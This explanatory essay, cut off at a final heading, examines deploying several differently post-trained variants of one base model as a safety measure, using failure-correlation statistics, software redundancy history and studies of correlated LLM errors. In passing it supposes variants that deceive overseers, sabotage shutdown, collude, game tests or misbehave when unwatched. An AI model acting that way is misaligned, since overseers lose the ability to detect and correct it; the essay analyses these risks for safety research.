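# Training several differently post-trained models from one base model as a safety strategy

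## The strategy and the argument for it

One proposed strategy for lowering the risk from advanced AI systems is to train several differently post-trained models from one base model. Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. In pretraining, they train a network to predict text from a very large corpus, which produces the base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant. A developer who follows the strategy pretrains one base model, then makes several assistants from it by varying the post-training data, the way answers are scored or the written principles.

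Post-training can go wrong in ways that tests miss, leaving a model misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developer did not intend. If a company runs a million copies of that model, every copy has the flaw. If the company instead runs several models post-trained in different ways from the same base model, they might not all have the flaw, and those without it could limit the damage or expose the others. How well this would work is mostly unknown. Few experiments test the strategy directly, and much of the argument for it relies on research into related problems.

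### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text. If the text is a question, the model may answer it, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. Millions of authors wrote its training text, so it has learned to simulate many characters, or personas, but none of them is the default yet.

Developers usually begin with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers written by people or other models, and train the network to reproduce those answers. They then collect preference data by having the model produce two answers to the same prompt and a person or another model mark the better one. From many such pairs they train a reward model, which gives any answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*. The usual method models the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This probability is 50% when the scores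 are equal and about 88% when A scores 2 points higher.

Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) towards whatever scored well. A common version maximises the average of

*r(x, y) − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)*

where KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the copy it started from, and β sets the price of moving. This penalty matters for the strategy. With a high β, two variants will stay close to their common starting point, and so to each other, however different their reward models are. Developers also run reinforcement learning on tasks that need no reward model, such as code that either passes its tests or fails them.

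A principles document, also called a constitution or model spec, states the values and conduct the developer intends. Developers can use it at several of these stages. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, described two in an earlier account of its method. The model first critiques and revises its own answers using the principles, and reinforcement learning then uses AI feedback based on the same principles instead of human feedback. An explainer from TDWI (2026), a data-education organisation, adds that a separate model, trained on the constitution, compares pairs of answers. The practice has since grown, and Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists training on documents that accord with the constitution, demonstrations of good responses to difficult questions, and a diverse set of reinforcement-learning environments. Anthropic found that each of the three lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour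 in honeypot evaluations, which are staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave.

### Where the process can fork

At the end of any stage the developer can save the weights and continue from them in more than one way.

| Fork after | What can still differ | What the resulting models share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | The whole of post-training | The corpus, the architecture and the base weights |
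| Training on principles documents | Demonstrations, preference data, reward model, reinforcement learning | All of that, plus the same reading about the intended character |
| Demonstrations | Preference data, reward model, reinforcement learning | All of that, plus the same first examples of how an assistant answers |
| Training of the reward model | Reinforcement-learning tasks, their order, the size of β | All of that, plus the same standard of a good answer |

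Forking late saves money because the models share the cost of all training before the fork. Suppose, for illustration, that pretraining costs 10 units and one round of post-training costs 1. Five models from one base would cost 15 units, while five trained from scratch would cost 55. The saving is proportionally smaller when post-training costs more. If post-training cost as much as pretraining, the totals would be 60 and 100. Sharing a base does not make testing cheaper, because each model must be tested separately.

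Some developers already post-train different models from one base for capability reasons. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) describes a recent trend of post-training two models from a shared base, one for general instructions and one for complex reasoning, because training a single model to do both is more complicated.

### What counts as a variant

A post-training recipe is everything a developer does to a base model after pretraining, including the demonstrations, preference data, reward models, principles document and reinforcement-learning tasks it uses and the order in which it uses them. A variant is a model with its own weights, made by applying one such recipe to the shared base. The kinship of two models is the share of their training that happened before they diverged. In the invented example above, two variants that diverge right after pretraining share 10 of their 11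 units of training, so their kinship is about 91%.

High kinship does not guarantee similar behaviour. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* the company gives its present understanding that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. Its example is a rule always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. If Claude learned to follow the rule even where it does not serve the person, the lesson might generalise to being the kind of entity that protects itself first. If Anthropic is right about this, the last few percent of training can count for far more than their share. (The document offers this as a working belief and reports no experiment for it.)

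In one easy case, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) used four constitutions drawn from ethical systems to fine-tune different models from a single helpful-only model, which had been trained to assist without the usual refusals. The resulting models have different weights, but they are more closely related than models post-trained separately from the base model, because they also share the training that made the original model helpful.

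**One model under two system prompts** does not count as two variants, because both deployments use the same weights. A system prompt is a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. One prompt may make the model act as a curt legal assistant and another as a patient tutor. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, define character more broadly, as a set of stable behavioural dispositions. Their definition covers the system prompt, any classifiers that restrict the output, and even a group of AIs that works as one entity. That suits their question of how AI behaviour will affect society, but it suits this strategy less well, because the main concern here is a flaw in the weights, which a new prompt does not change. The distinction is not absolute, since a flaw that only one of the two prompts brings out will not affect the other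 deployment.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which its announcement calls "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" (quoted in Birchler, 2026, *Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are here*). According to BGR's *Claude Fable 5.1 Vs Claude Mythos 5.1*, paying subscribers can use Fable, while Mythos goes to scientists and cybersecurity researchers in a trusted-access programme. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points to a gap of 5.1 points between them on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks with no cyber content. The two share the same weights, so they are not differently post-trained variants, though someone who saw only the scores could easily think they were.

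Two product names can share one set of weights, but the safeguards mean that one name can also cover two sets. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when the predecessors launched in June, explained that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics, and that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. On paddo's reading of the system card for the 5.1 models, every successful break in Anthropic's own attack tests ran on the fallback model. This is a small warning for anyone who plans to mix models, because a second model brings its own weak points as well as its differences.

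**Two runs that differ only in random seed** produce different weights, because the seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of examples. The results are two variants of one recipe, and they are most useful as a control. If two recipes produce models that differ no more than these do, changing the recipe has achieved nothing. Kinship can't distinguish a change of seed from a change of recipe, because it counts only shared history. Two runs that branch from the base model and differ only in seed have the same kinship as two that branch there with wholly different recipes, even though the first pair's later training is nearly identical.

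**Two models from different developers.** If each company pretrained its own network, the models share no training run, so their kinship is zero and they are not variants of one base. They may well still fail alike, since their corpora overlap and, as MacAskill and Davidson note, companies may copy from each other what seems to work. If a second company instead fine-tunes a base model that the first has published, the two companies' assistants are variants in the full sense, because they share a base.

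### Why anyone would want variants

The idea grew out of a debate that alignment researchers began in 2020 about how similar the first very capable AI systems would be. The argument that they would be similar starts from the cost of training. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever has one will deploy many copies and fine-tune them for new jobs. Most other organisations will buy or license it. The few that build their own will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is extremely expensive. And once developers use the first system to help build the next, its alignment, good or bad, will probably carry over to the new system.

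If all that holds, the systems in use at any one time will be aligned to about the same degree, so there would be no aligned AIs to counter misaligned ones. Misaligned systems could wait and act together, so there might be no small, early failure as a warning. The outcome would depend almost entirely on aligning the first system.

Critics of the argument questioned whether similar methods lead to similar alignment. Companies may use the same algorithms but fine-tune on very different data, and alignment may depend a good deal on the fine-tuning. Defenders answered that fine-tuning matters only up to a point, because a sufficiently general system already has its aims and adapting it to a task only determines which task it does. The whole strategy depends on this dispute, since a single developer can deliberately break the homogeneity by varying the late stages of training only if those stages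 shape what a model is disposed to do. If they only select a task, the developer gets several copies of one system that have the same aims and differ only in the tasks they do.

Nobody should expect this variety to arise on its own. MacAskill and Davidson concede that competition may push frontier models into a narrow range of characters in some respects, though they also think the best world probably contains AI systems with many different characters. *A Thousand AI Constitutions* goes further and argues that each frontier lab should build many kinds of AI from many constitutions, partly to reduce risk. Current practice falls short of that. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its mainline, general-access models and says that some models for specialised uses do not fully fit it. Its models therefore vary somewhat, but the stated reason is specialised use. Anthropic also calls each Claude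 model its "best attempt" at a model that is both safe and beneficial, so its policy is to use one best recipe at a time.

### The argument as premises

The case for the strategy needs five claims:

1. Different post-training recipes change a model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to act in certain ways even in situations it never met in training, and not only its style.
2. The changes make the dangerous failures less correlated, so that one variant's failure says less about whether the others will fail.
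3. No defect of the shared base model is enough to defeat every variant at once.
4. A portfolio, meaning a set of variants in use or in readiness together, is safer than the single variant that tests best.
5. The developer can use disagreement between variants, for instance to catch a bad action before it does harm.

Early evidence for premise 1 is mixed, with separate post-training sometimes changing safety behaviour and sometimes barely affecting it. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compared a model trained on principles gathered from the public with one trained on a developer's own. The public's model showed lower bias on nine social dimensions and matched the other on language, mathematics and helpful-harmless tests. On contentious topics, the two seemed to differ in line with their principles. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found that the instruction-following version of Ministral-3-14B,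 an open model from the French company Mistral, was consistently safer than the reasoning version. By contrast, Alibaba's separately post-trained Qwen models reacted to changes of thinking mode and to attacks through their written reasoning much as the rest of the Qwen3 series did. These comparisons covered bias, tone and resistance to attack, but did not test whether a frontier model would deceive its overseers.

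Premise 1 could be true and premise 2 false. For example, two variants might give quite different advice about politics or grief, yet both sabotage an attempt to shut them down. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that combining alignment techniques helps only to the extent that the techniques do not fail under the same conditions. The same reasoning applies to sibling models.

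The shared base model is the most obvious possible cause of a common-mode failure, in which all the variants fail at once however differently they were post-trained. This is why premise 3 is a separate premise. MacAskill and Davidson raise the possibility in a footnote that pretraining data might already steer AI personas towards a small number of types, or make some dispositions hard to overcome, but they offer no evidence for it. If this is true, a developer could write ten very different constitutions and get only two or three distinct personas.

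Premise 4 compares two effects of adding variants, and advocates of diversity tend to overlook the second. More variants raise the chance that at least one is sound, but also the chance that at least one is not, and every variant added to the one that tested best is by definition a model that tested worse. Which effect matters more depends on the danger function, which is the probability of catastrophe as a function of the share of deployed models that are misaligned. If a single misaligned model can do irreparable harm, deploying several variants is worse than deploying only the one that tested best.

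Premise 5 is partly a separate route to the same end. A developer who rejects premise 4 and deploys only the best variant could still use others internally to check its work. This requires variants that differ in ways that matter for checking and don't cover for one another. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists similarity between actors, such as shared histories and objectives, as one condition that makes collusion easier, and diversity as one that disrupts it. Variants of one base share most of their history by design, but a developer can try to vary their objectives, and even two misaligned variants may have different goals.

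## What it means for failures to be independent

The argument's second premise is that different recipes make the dangerous failures less correlated. Testing this requires counting failures. Suppose a developer tests two variants, A and B, on a large random sample of the situations they will meet in use, and marks each response as a failure or a success. If A fails in a share *p*A of the situations and B fails in a share *p*B, their failures are independent when both fail in exactly *p*A × *p*B of them. Learning that A failed then doesn't change the chance that B failed. Independent variants that each fail in 5% of situations will still both fail in 0.25% of them.

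Failure correlation measures the departure from that baseline. With *p*AB for the share on which both fail, it is

ρ = (*p*AB − *p*A·*p*B) / √(*p*A(1 − *p*A) · *p*B(1 − *p*B))

The numerator is the rate of joint failure minus the rate expected under independence, and the denominator scales the result so that ρ is 1 when the two variants fail in exactly the same situations. ρ is 0 if the failures are independent and negative if the variants fail together less often than they would by chance. If the two variants with 5% failure rates fail together in 2.5% of situations, ρ is 0.0225 / 0.0475, or about 0.47.

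A high ρ may come from common-mode failures, in which a single cause makes every variant fail at once. It may also arise because some situations are hard for all the variants, and each fails in them for its own reasons. Engineers who build redundant hardware often summarise common causes in a β-factor, the probability that when one component fails the others have failed too, from the same cause. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reports values between 0.07 and 0.4 from sparse data. He also cites a system that needs any two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail on 1.8% of demands, but realistic common causes reduce that to 0.5%.

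### Style, answers, errors and dispositions

Two variants can differ in style without differing in any way that matters for safety. For example, a user might ask both whether two medicines are safe to take together. One replies in a blunt sentence and the other in three sympathetic paragraphs, but both wrongly say yes and falsely claim to have checked a drug database. They share the factual error and the disposition to claim work they did not do.

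Different wrong answers do little to show that two variants fail independently. Suppose the correct sum of a column of figures is 4,130, and one variant gives 4,120 while the other gives 4,310. Both have failed on the same input, and if both also say in their output that they double-checked, their dispositions match as well. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, count such cases as coincident errors, just like identical wrong outputs. They had flight control in mind and assumed that nobody could step in after a disagreement. Two different wrong answers are still of some use to a developer who has someone available to investigate disagreements.

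Errors are easy to confuse with dispositions. An error is a single response that falls short of the correct answer. A disposition is a tendency across situations, and a test that never creates the situations that bring it out will not detect it. Two variants with different dispositions may make the same error, as when both fail to prove a theorem but one admits that it is stuck and the other presents a bogus proof. Two variants may also share a disposition but make different errors, as when one is weak at geometry and the other at tax law, but both hide their mistakes from the user. The strategy depends on dispositions, but errors are much easier to measure because exam questions have answer keys. A low error correlation on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that two variants would not both deceive their overseers under the same conditions.

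The mathematics below applies to either, if "failure" has a fixed meaning. For dispositions, a failure is an instance of misbehaviour, and the inputs must include situations that might provoke it.

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a similar chain for ordinary software. Differences in how teams work lead to differences between their programs, which affect whether the programs fail on the same inputs. The only goal is to have programs that fail on different inputs. In the strategy discussed here, a change in the post-training recipe is at the start of the chain, and differences in the models' style and answers are in the middle.

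### How many variants a portfolio is worth

A standard piece of statistics converts correlation into an effective number of variants. Take N quantities with the same variance and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of their mean is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of one of them. For independent quantities it would be 1/N times. The correlated set therefore averages out its members' errors only as well as a smaller independent set of size

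N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For five variants, this gives an effective number of 5 at ρ = 0, 1.67 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.09 at ρ = 0.9. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ however many variants a developer trains, so variants that correlate at 0.5 will never be equivalent to more than two independent ones.

The formula describes how much the share of failing variants fluctuates between situations. It does not give the probability that all of them fail at once, which a developer most wants to know.

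### The software precedent

Software engineers developed a similar idea called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority output wins. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and notes that people have begun experimenting with it again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The method was in use by the mid-1980s. The Airbus A310, for instance, ran two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart.

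Reliability calculations for multi-version programming assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment they ran in 1984 and published in full in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. It first had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. Each program got a different set, because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241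 output values differed from those of a reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million cases, given their individual failure rates. They failed together on 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of those cases. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

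In the published results, program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 cases, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. Program 20 would therefore have been no help as a backup for program 8. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.3. Yet ρ for the pair is only about 0.59, which corresponds to 1.26 effective programs, because program 20 also failed on 613 other cases.

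Some programmers had made the same mistake, and Knight and Leveson found no defect in the specification behind the shared faults. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. But a shared mistake did not always mean shared failures. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited precision. That fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, and more than one of them failed on only eight inputs.

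Knight and Leveson acknowledged that their experiment had limits. It covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of outside experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. After some proponents of N-version programming attacked the work, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* described it as a test of one hypothesis, statistical independence. Knight and Leveson never claimed that multiple versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that when the two calculated the reliability of every possible trio under majority voting, the average trio was ten times as reliable as the average single program. Some trios, however, were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

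This is only an analogy for sibling models. But the programmers had no training run in common, and their programs still failed together. A developer whose variants share most of their training has little basis for assuming that their failures will be independent.

### Why separate work still fails together

Eckhardt and Lee showed that separate development does not produce independent failures even when the separation is perfect. Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given task. For each input, let θ be the share of those programs that fail on it, so that θ measures how difficult the input is. Now pick two programs at random, with no influence of one choice on the other. On an input of difficulty θ the first fails with probability θ, the second fails with probability θ, and both fail with probability θ². The overall chance of joint failure is the average of θ² over all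 inputs. By the definition of variance,

E(θ²) = (Eθ)² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over inputs. The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The second cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 10% of inputs have θ = 0.5 and no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 5% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. They actually both fail on 2.5%, because both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing rises from 5% to 50%. This happens without any copying between the programs or any single defect behind the failures.

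Variation in difficulty across inputs can make voting much less reliable than independence would predict. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented but plausible distributions, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five such programs would fail less than once in a billion runs. With varying difficulty, it takes seventeen programs to reach that level. On any input where more than half of possible programs fail, voting increases the chance of failure. If 60% fail, the failure rate is 60% for a single program, 65% for a majority vote of three and 68% for a majority vote of five.

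The model carries over to variants with two changes. First, θ has to be defined for a particular base model, as the share of possible post-training runs from that base whose result would fail in a given situation. A defect that no run removes gives θ = 1 wherever it shows, which is a common-mode failure in the strict sense. If θ is 1 in some situations and 0 in all others, two variants fail together exactly as often as one fails alone. Second, the model has to allow for randomness in each variant's failures. A program that fails on an input will always fail on it, but a language model usually samples its words and may fail on a prompt it handled before. Littlewood extended the model to hardware such as pumps, which also fail erratically, and the argument kept the same structure.

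For dispositions, a "difficult" situation might be one in which deception would benefit the model and nobody seems to be watching. Situations probably vary a great deal in how strongly they encourage deception. If they do, variants produced by repeated runs of a single recipe will tend to deceive in the same situations.

### Making the recipes differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's programs all come from one population, which corresponds to running one recipe with different random seeds. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered two populations, each produced by its own method. Every input now has two difficulties, θA for the first method and θB for the second. If one program comes from each, the chance that both fail is

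E(θA·θB) = E(θA)·E(θB) + Cov(θA, θB)

The extra term is now a covariance, which measures whether θA and θB tend to be high on the same inputs. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two programs made by different methods could fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

The earlier numbers show how much the chance of programs failing together depends on the overlap between their methods' hard inputs. Suppose each method has its own hard 10% of inputs, on which its programs fail half the time, and that they never fail on the rest.

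| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Both programs fail on | Compared with independence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 2.5% | Ten times as often |
| Half | 1.25% | Five times as often |
| A tenth | 0.25% | Equally often |
| None | 0% | Never |

This is the best theoretical case for varying recipes deliberately. Several runs of one recipe can at best match independence, and only if all situations are equally difficult, which is unlikely. Models from different recipes can do better than independence. Even a positive covariance can leave the developer better off, as the second row shows. If one working model is enough, the recipes really do differ, and pairs made with either recipe alone would be equally reliable, then a mixed pair is on average more reliable than either of those pairs.

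This requires the situations that are hard for one recipe to be easy for another. Suppose a recipe built on human ratings tends to produce variants that flatter users, and one built on automated tests tends to produce variants that cheat on the tests. Their failures would then occur in different situations. If both recipes also produce variants that misbehave when unsupervised, those failures will still coincide, however different the recipes look. A flaw in the shared base raises θA and θB in the same situations, which increases their covariance.

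Few developers could say in advance which situations a recipe makes hard. Littlewood and colleagues complain similarly that engineers seldom know the strengths of a software method. At best, engineers know which mistakes a method makes likely, but not how often those mistakes will cause failures in use. The second method must also be good enough. In the example, a mixed pair would do worse than two programs from A if B's programs failed more than half the time on A's hard inputs, however well they did elsewhere. The result also does not extend to every design. Under majority voting among three programs, a mixture of equally reliable methods can be worse than a single method. Littlewood and Miller found negative covariance in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call "rather a contrived" case. The correlation was positive in the data from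 Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, and Littlewood thought that negatively correlated failures might be "very rare" in practice.

### Rare and severe failures

Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture all this, because the chance of joint failure varies from input to input. Their doubt matters more as the number of variants grows. If five variants have θ = 0.5 in 10% of situations and θ = 0 in the rest, all five fail together in 0.31% of situations. If five other variants are all certain to fail in 2.4% of situations and fail independently 2.6% of the time elsewhere, all five fail together in 2.4% of situations, nearly eight times as often. In both cases, each variant fails 5% of the time overall and ρ is 0.47 for every pair. A developer who reported only the average correlation, or the effective number of 1.7 that follows from it, could not distinguish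 the two portfolios.

An average over all failures also gives the most weight to the most common ones, which are mostly harmless. Suppose five variants each make ordinary mistakes 5% of the time, independently of one another, but in one situation in 100,000 they all deceive their overseers because of something they share. Their measured ρ would be about 0.0002. The formula would then give almost exactly five effective variants, even though the portfolio has only one effective variant with respect to deception.

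Severe failures may be too rare for their correlation to be measured separately. According to Littlewood and colleagues, it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 46,000 to be as confident that it fails no more than once in 10,000. By the same rule, ruling out the joint deception in the example would take about 460,000 tests, all drawn from the situations the variants will meet in real use. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify the assumption of independence where failures must be extremely rare. A model that can tell a test from real use makes the problem worse, because it may pass all 460,000 tests and still deceive its overseers afterwards.

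## How strongly language models' errors are correlated

Like Knight and Leveson's programs, language models from different companies tend to fail on the same inputs. A developer considering several variants of one base model therefore needs to know how much the shared base adds to the error correlation already found between unrelated models.

### When two models are both wrong

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on three sets of answers. Two came from public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 open models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. For the third set, 20 models rated how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of these 1,800 pairings by hand.

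For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers counted how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Using only these questions stops two good models from looking similar merely because both know the right answers. Models that chose at random among the wrong options would agree 33% of the time on HELM and 12.7% of the time on Hugging Face. On average, the models actually agreed 60% of the time on HELM and 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face. Every pair on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

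This agreement rate differs from the ρ defined earlier because it ignores how often both models fail. Two models that each fail independently on 30% of questions will both fail on 9%. If they gave the same wrong answer to every question in that 9%, the agreement rate would be 100%, but ρ would still be zero. The agreement rate matters most to someone who uses disagreement between models to detect errors, since this method misses errors when both models give the same wrong answer.

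When pairs of models tend to agree, a larger group of models can all reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, in which case rejecting them was correct.

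### What a shared base adds

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair raises or lowers its agreement rate, holding the others constant. The last row below is the sum of three coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination of the two.

| Agreement when both models are wrong | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
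| Unrelated pair of average accuracy | 0.398 | 0.602 |
| Added by a shared developer | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Added by a shared architecture | 0.076 | Not available |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | 0.050 | 0.136 |

On Hugging Face, two models with no known relationship agree 27 percentage points more often than chance. Two models with the same developer and architecture agree 41 points more often, so about two-thirds of that excess also appears between unrelated models. If a shared architecture meant a shared base model, a developer who used separate bases would remove less than half of the agreement on questions like these.

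But "same architecture" is only a proxy for shared pretrained weights, because it is based on a Hugging Face label for the software class that loads the model. The Llama label covers Meta's own models, but also Falcon3, a DeepSeek model and a Yi model, which other organisations pretrained. It also covers Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which cannot have the same weights. Models that share pretrained weights can also have different labels. For example, one fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-3 has the Mistral label. Because of these mismatches, 0.076 probably underestimates what a shared base adds.

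Two pairs of models on HELM suggest how large the effect of a relationship between models could be. Llama 3.2 90B, a vision model that Meta built on a language model related to Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer as Llama 3.1 70B on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. If there is an undisclosed link, some of the pairs counted as unrelated are related, which would make the measured effect of a relationship too small.

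### Better models make more similar mistakes

On HELM, how often two models make the same errors depends more on their accuracy than on whether they share a developer. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 14 percentage points more often when both are wrong, while sharing a developer adds 2 points. This is discouraging for a strategy meant for the most capable models, although the models in these datasets are now old.

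Part of the correlation may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that better models are more likely to choose those. Errors in the answer key would also raise the correlation, because good models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how likely models in general are to choose each wrong answer to a question. They scored the pair's agreement on a scale where 0 is chance under that baseline and 1 is the maximum. Agreement was still above chance on average across ten benchmarks, but the averages for groups of pairs were only about 0.09 to 0.17. Much of the agreement beyond random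 guessing therefore seems to come from wrong answers that models in general tend to choose, though the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

The researchers also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They had the models answer 100 open-ended prompts and ran the answers through a file compressor, which shrinks two texts more when they share patterns. After correcting for how often each character appears, they found that the most different fifth of pairs had about half the excess agreement of the most similar pairs. Differences in the answers' meaning alone had almost no relationship with excess agreement (0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different). A developer could apply the same test to variants, but two variants that express quite different views may still make the same mistakes.

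### When one model marks another's work

Correlated errors are a problem when one model grades another, a common practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. To test this, Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each developer or architecture and graded all the other models against its answers. They then compared each model's score with its true accuracy.

Suppose a judge model grades another model by comparing its answers with the judge's own. The judge is right on 80% of questions, the other model is right on 60%, and both are wrong on 15%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge wrongly gives the model credit on 9% of all questions. It also wrongly marks the model down on the 5% that only the model got right. The model therefore scores 64%, 4 points too high. If the two gave the same wrong answer on 90% of the questions they both miss, the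 score would be 68.5%.

Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself and overrated less accurate ones, often overrating those from its own developer or with its own architecture the most. A variant that checks a sibling's answers in this way will accept the mistakes they share, making the sibling look more reliable than it is.

### Forecasts and estimates

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. By the formula given earlier, three such forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones, slightly fewer than the 1.3 Spiro reports. Some models may have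 seen the outcomes in training, so Spiro repeated the analysis without the 27% of questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation rose only from 0.77 to 0.78.

These figures probably overstate how far the models share mistakes. Every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome, which makes errors correlate even between forecasters who know nothing. Suppose two of them answer with independent random numbers averaging 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and half the questions resolve yes. Their errors will correlate at 0.86. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research and may not rest on the same calculation. The stronger evidence of a common fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 points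 on average. (The résumé ratings have a milder version of this problem, since any mistake by the human rater enters every model's error.)

Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, found clearer cases of shared mistakes. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and all four got the same 172 wrong. About 44% of those concerned whether a script had a religious use. Fukui attributes the pattern to training text the companies share. That is plausible, but the study did not vary the training text, and vague questions or disputed entries in the reference database could also make all four models appear wrong.

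In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) studied Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 when the true value is 100 has an error of +1. Then they split each error into the model's overall bias, its average error on that question, and a remainder that changes each time the model answers.

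A typical model's average error on each question accounted for about 91% of the variance in its errors. The errors in two answers from the same model therefore correlated at 0.906, while those in answers from two different models correlated at 0.591. By the effective-number formula, thirty answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from thirty different models would be equivalent to 1.65. In practice, teams of thirty copies had a median of 1.7% less error than a single copy. If the errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

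The copies gave these answers without influencing one another, and apart from the error they shared on each question, their errors were uncorrelated. They failed together because the same questions led all of them to err in the same direction, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts for programs when some inputs are harder than others. Three rounds of debate made the copies' answers much more alike but did not change the shared error.

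The error correlation between sibling variants would presumably fall between 0.591 and 0.906, since they share more than two unrelated models do and less than two copies of one model. Even at 0.591, averaging would gain little. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none did significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. However, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with the average for five teams that each used copies of one of those models.

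### Why family matters in some studies and not in others

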